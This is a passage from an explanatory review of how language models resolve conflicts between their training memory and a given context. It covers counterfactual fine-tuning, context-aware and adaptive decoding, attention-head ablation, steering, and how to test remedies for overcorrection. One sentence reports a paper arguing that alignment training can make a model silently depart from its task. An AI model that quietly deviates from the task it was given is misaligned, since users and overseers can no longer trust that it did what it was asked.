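The easiest proactive remedy for a model is a better prompt, but solved examples, requests for more thinking and instructions to look for hidden conditions have had small or mixed effects. A more lasting remedy is *fine-tuning*, which trains an existing model further on selected examples.

Researchers can teach a model to follow its context by taking a question and a passage that answers it, replacing the answer in the passage with another name, and training the model to give the new name. For example, if "Paris" is replaced with "Lyon" in a passage about the capital of France, each training step makes the model more likely to answer "Lyon" when given that passage. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) is a dataset of such substitutions, intended for models that answer from retrieved documents.

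Several rules would fit these examples equally well. The model could learn to use the passage when it answers the question, to copy any suitable name from the passage, or to avoid the best-known answer. Adding unaltered passages makes the last rule fail, because the best-known answer is correct for them. The copying rule fails if the added passages also include some that contain suitable names but don't answer the question. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022), Daliang Li and colleagues proposed adding both altered and irrelevant passages to ordinary training data.

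Copying is a realistic danger, since irrelevant sentences already misled some of the models in Liu and Chu's experiments. Fine-tuning only on altered passages could make such models even easier to mislead.

Practice had a comparable side effect in MacLeod and Dunbar's experiment, where it moved the interference from naming shapes to naming colours. A model trained heavily on fictional capitals might likewise get worse at answering questions about real ones, and a test that used only altered passages would not reveal this.

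Other stages of training may also counteract the remedy. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues that alignment training, which developers use to make models helpful and safe, can cause a model to silently depart from the task.

### Context-aware decoding

*Context-aware decoding* leaves the weights alone and changes how the program turns a model's probabilities into a token. Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced it, and Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, compare it with its successors. For each token, the program does the following:

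1. It runs the model on the question with the context and records the probabilities, $p_{\text{with}}$.
2. It runs the same model on the question alone and records $p_{\text{without}}$.
3. It divides the first probability of each token by the second, to find how much the context changed it.
4. It multiplies $p_{\text{with}}$ by that ratio, raised to a power $\alpha$, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

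$$q(y) \propto p_{\text{with}}(y) \left[ \frac{p_{\text{with}}(y)}{p_{\text{without}}(y)} \right]^{\alpha}$$

Suppose a story moves the capital of France to Lyon, but the model still gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Lyon". This example uses invented probabilities, only two possible answers, and $\alpha = 1$.

| | Paris | Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the story | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability without the story | 0.96 | 0.04 |
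| Ratio | 0.625 | 10 |
| Probability with the story × ratio | 0.375 | 4 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The story made "Lyon" ten times as probable, and the method applies that change a second time, which is enough to correct the override. If the story had made no difference, both ratios would be 1 and the method would change nothing. The method is reactive in this sense, although someone has to choose $\alpha$ in advance.

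A more confident override needs a larger $\alpha$ to correct it. In the earlier example, Model B gave "Lyon" a probability of only 0.01, though this was ten times its probability in the story where the capital stayed in Paris. With that second story as the comparison, an $\alpha$ of 1 raises "Lyon" to only about 0.09. "Lyon" becomes the most likely answer only when $\alpha$ reaches about 2.

The formula works the same way whether the context is true or false. If a user asks about the real France and the context is a web page that wrongly names Lyon, the same probabilities lead the method to replace the right answer with Lyon.

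Jiang and colleagues tested this on four open models with 7 to 13 billion weights, using three groups of 400 questions for each model. They first asked each model the questions without any context to find out which answers it knew. These are the percentages of answers from Llama3-8B that exactly matched the expected one:

| Method | True context, answer unknown to the model | False context, answer known | True context, answer known |
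|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| Context-aware decoding ($\alpha$ = 1) | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| AdaCAD | 51.5 | 3.3 | 48.5 |
| Adaptive Regime Routing | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |

Context-aware decoding did much worse than ordinary decoding even when the context was true. One reason is that it distorts the rest of the reply. When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama3-8B copied the whole sentence from the context instead of stopping at "Sudan". Qwen2.5-7B shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". The method also greatly boosts tokens that are almost impossible without the context, and Mistral-7B sometimes produced rows of underscores. These replies count as errors even when they contain the right name, so the scores exaggerate how often the method chose the wrong answer.

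The first column is also a poor test of overrides. A model that fails a question without context may not have learned the answer, so it may have no familiar answer to suppress. In an override, ordinary decoding that takes the most probable token always gives the wrong answer, so correcting it requires some additional intervention.

### Adjusting the push to the conflict

AdaCAD, one of the adaptive methods in the table, replaces the fixed $\alpha$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, the divergence is about 0.15 in the invented example. Using this value as $\alpha$ raises the probability of "Lyon" from 40 to just over 50 percent, barely enough to change the answer.

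A weaker push toward the context lowers scores less. Across five sets of questions, Llama3-8B averaged 32.1 percent with AdaCAD and 13.2 percent with an $\alpha$ of 1, but it averaged 35.4 percent with ordinary decoding. AdaCAD beat ordinary decoding in only one of the four models, by about a tenth of a point. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) describes a method that predicts conflict for each sentence from the model's attention patterns, then adjusts the push to the severity of the conflict.

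A measure of conflict doesn't show which answer to favour. Participants in a Stroop experiment know which to give because they are instructed to name the ink colour. But when a document contradicts what a model learned in training, the prompt may not specify which to trust. Jiang and colleagues checked whether the most probable token changed when they added the context, and found that this was little better than chance at showing which answer to favour.

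A method called Adaptive Regime Routing compares how confident the model is in its top answer with and without the context. It pushes the model towards the context if the model is more confident with it, and back towards what the model would have answered without it if the model is less confident.

Across the four models, this method raised accuracy with a false context from 1–5 percent to 16–33 percent. When the context was true and the model didn't know the answer, it raised Llama3-8B's accuracy by 15.5 points but lowered that of the other three models by 2 to 4 points. It also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on Natural Questions, a standard test where the context is true, from 60 to 48 percent.

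The rule protects models from false documents, but it can worsen overrides by making models less likely to follow fiction. In the invented example, the model's top answer has a probability of 0.96 without the story and 0.60 with it. Because of this drop, the method gives the context less weight, which lowers the probability of "Lyon" from 0.40 to about 0.30. But the drop occurred because the story was competing with a strong default, which is when a model needs help to follow the story.

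These decoding methods all require the model's probabilities, so they don't work with services that return only text. The four models compared were also old and small, so the gains and losses may differ in size for current models.

### Attention heads and steering directions

Researchers can also intervene inside a model. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), Zhuoran Jin and colleagues found that some attention heads mainly supply remembered facts and others mainly supply facts from the prompt. Switching off one kind makes the model rely more on the other. Liu and Chu switched off heads that copied from the prompt. This would help when the prompt contains irrelevant sentences, but it could make overrides more common.

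Gaotang Li and colleagues found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) that the same influential head can contribute to both the model's use of memory and its use of context. Switching off such a head to weaken a default could therefore also weaken the model's use of the story.

*Steering* adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations instead of removing a component. If $h$ stands for the activations at some layer, the model continues with

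$$h' = h + c\,v$$

where $v$ is the pattern, or direction, and $c$ is its strength. One way to find $v$ is to average the activations in runs where the model follows the context, and subtract the average from runs where it follows its memory. A positive $c$ then favours the context and a negative $c$ favours memory.

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2025) reports that a single direction in one layer can control whether a model follows the context or its default answer. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) presents a direction that generalises across different knowledge conflicts. When pieces of evidence in the prompt contradict each other, Yang and colleagues steer the model to take in more of the evidence. Their method needs no training or labelled examples.

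Steering towards the context in general avoids a problem with Rana's late shifts, which could themselves supply a particular answer. A direction that works for many questions doesn't contain the word "Lyon", so if it changes the answer from "Paris" to "Lyon", the model must have taken "Lyon" from the prompt, though it may only have copied the word. Someone also has to choose $c$, and a value strong enough to correct a confident override may also make the model answer from a false web page.

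### A controller inspired by the anterior cingulate cortex

The agent in *PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the psychological theory, at least in name. It has a controller, itself a language model, that the researchers compare with the anterior cingulate cortex. The controller receives the situation, the agent's personality and emotional state, and memories from two stores, one for facts and one for emotional interpretations. The prompt presents the competing pressures, and the controller selects what the agent says and does. But the equations that describe the agent contain no measure of conflict like Botvinick and colleagues' formula.

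The experiment used three invented situations. In one, a teacher called Sara finds an unpaid electricity bill, and her husband says it is no big deal. Each situation had 36 emotional memories, ten of which the researchers had marked as critical. The full agent first selected the 30 memories closest in meaning to the situation, then kept the ten with the highest emotional importance. On average, these included 9.3 of the ten critical memories, compared with 5.0 when the agent selected by meaning alone and 6.7 when it had a single store for both kinds of memory.

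This result was almost inevitable in Sara's case, because sorting by importance was certain to keep every critical memory among the 30 candidates. Her critical memories had importance scores of 0.82 to 0.98, and none of the others scored above 0.78.

Better retrieval didn't clearly improve behaviour. Five people rated 27 responses without knowing which version had produced them, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. All three versions had the same controller, so the experiment tested how the agent selects memories, not whether the controller helps. None of the situations had a familiar wrong answer, so they couldn't show whether the agent would correct an override.

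### Overcorrection and a minimum test

A remedy can reduce overrides by teaching a model a crude rule that fails elsewhere. This table shows how three such rules would perform on four kinds of item.

| Item | Right answer | Always give the familiar answer | Always avoid the familiar answer | Always believe the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incongruent: a story moves the capital of France to Lyon | Lyon | Wrong | Right | Right |
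| Congruent: the story keeps the capital in Paris, and a character visits Lyon | Paris | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Congruent, with a false text: a question about the real France comes with a page that names Lyon | Paris | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Neutral: a made-up country has its capital at Lyon | Lyon | No familiar answer | Right | Right |

A model that always avoids the familiar answer would get full marks on a test with only incongruent items, and so would a model that always follows the text. Ordinary congruent items are enough to detect the first model, but detecting the second requires an item with a false text. The question in that item has to make clear that it is about the real country, because otherwise "Lyon" could be a reasonable answer.

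If a remedy reduces errors on neutral items as much as on incongruent ones, it has probably made the model better at reading stories in general. A remedy for overrides should reduce the difference in errors between the two kinds of item.

Researchers therefore need to report at least two error rates before and after the remedy: how often the model gives the familiar answer when it is wrong, and how often it rejects that answer when it is right. Let $G$ be the fall in the first rate, $L$ the rise in the second, and $f$ the share of incongruent questions in everyday use. If both errors are equally harmful and the rest of the questions are congruent, the remedy reduces the total number of errors only if

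$$f\,G > (1-f)\,L$$

Suppose a remedy halves errors on incongruent questions from 40 to 20 percent but raises errors on congruent ones from 2 to 6 percent. It lowers the overall error rate only if more than one question in six is incongruent. If only one in a hundred is, the overall rate rises from 2.4 to 6.1 percent. The familiar answer is usually right in ordinary use, so even a small loss on congruent questions can outweigh a large gain on incongruent ones.

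Fine-tuned models should also be tested on items whose default answers didn't appear in training. For instance, a model trained on altered capitals could be tested on altered riddles to check that it hasn't just learned a new set of answers.

A remedy that adapts to measured conflict also needs to be compared with a version that applies the same pushes to randomly chosen items. If the random version corrects as many overrides and causes no more errors elsewhere, measuring the conflict did not help. A similar test of a controller like PsychoAgent's would give one copy of the agent a real conflict signal and another copy signals from unrelated situations.
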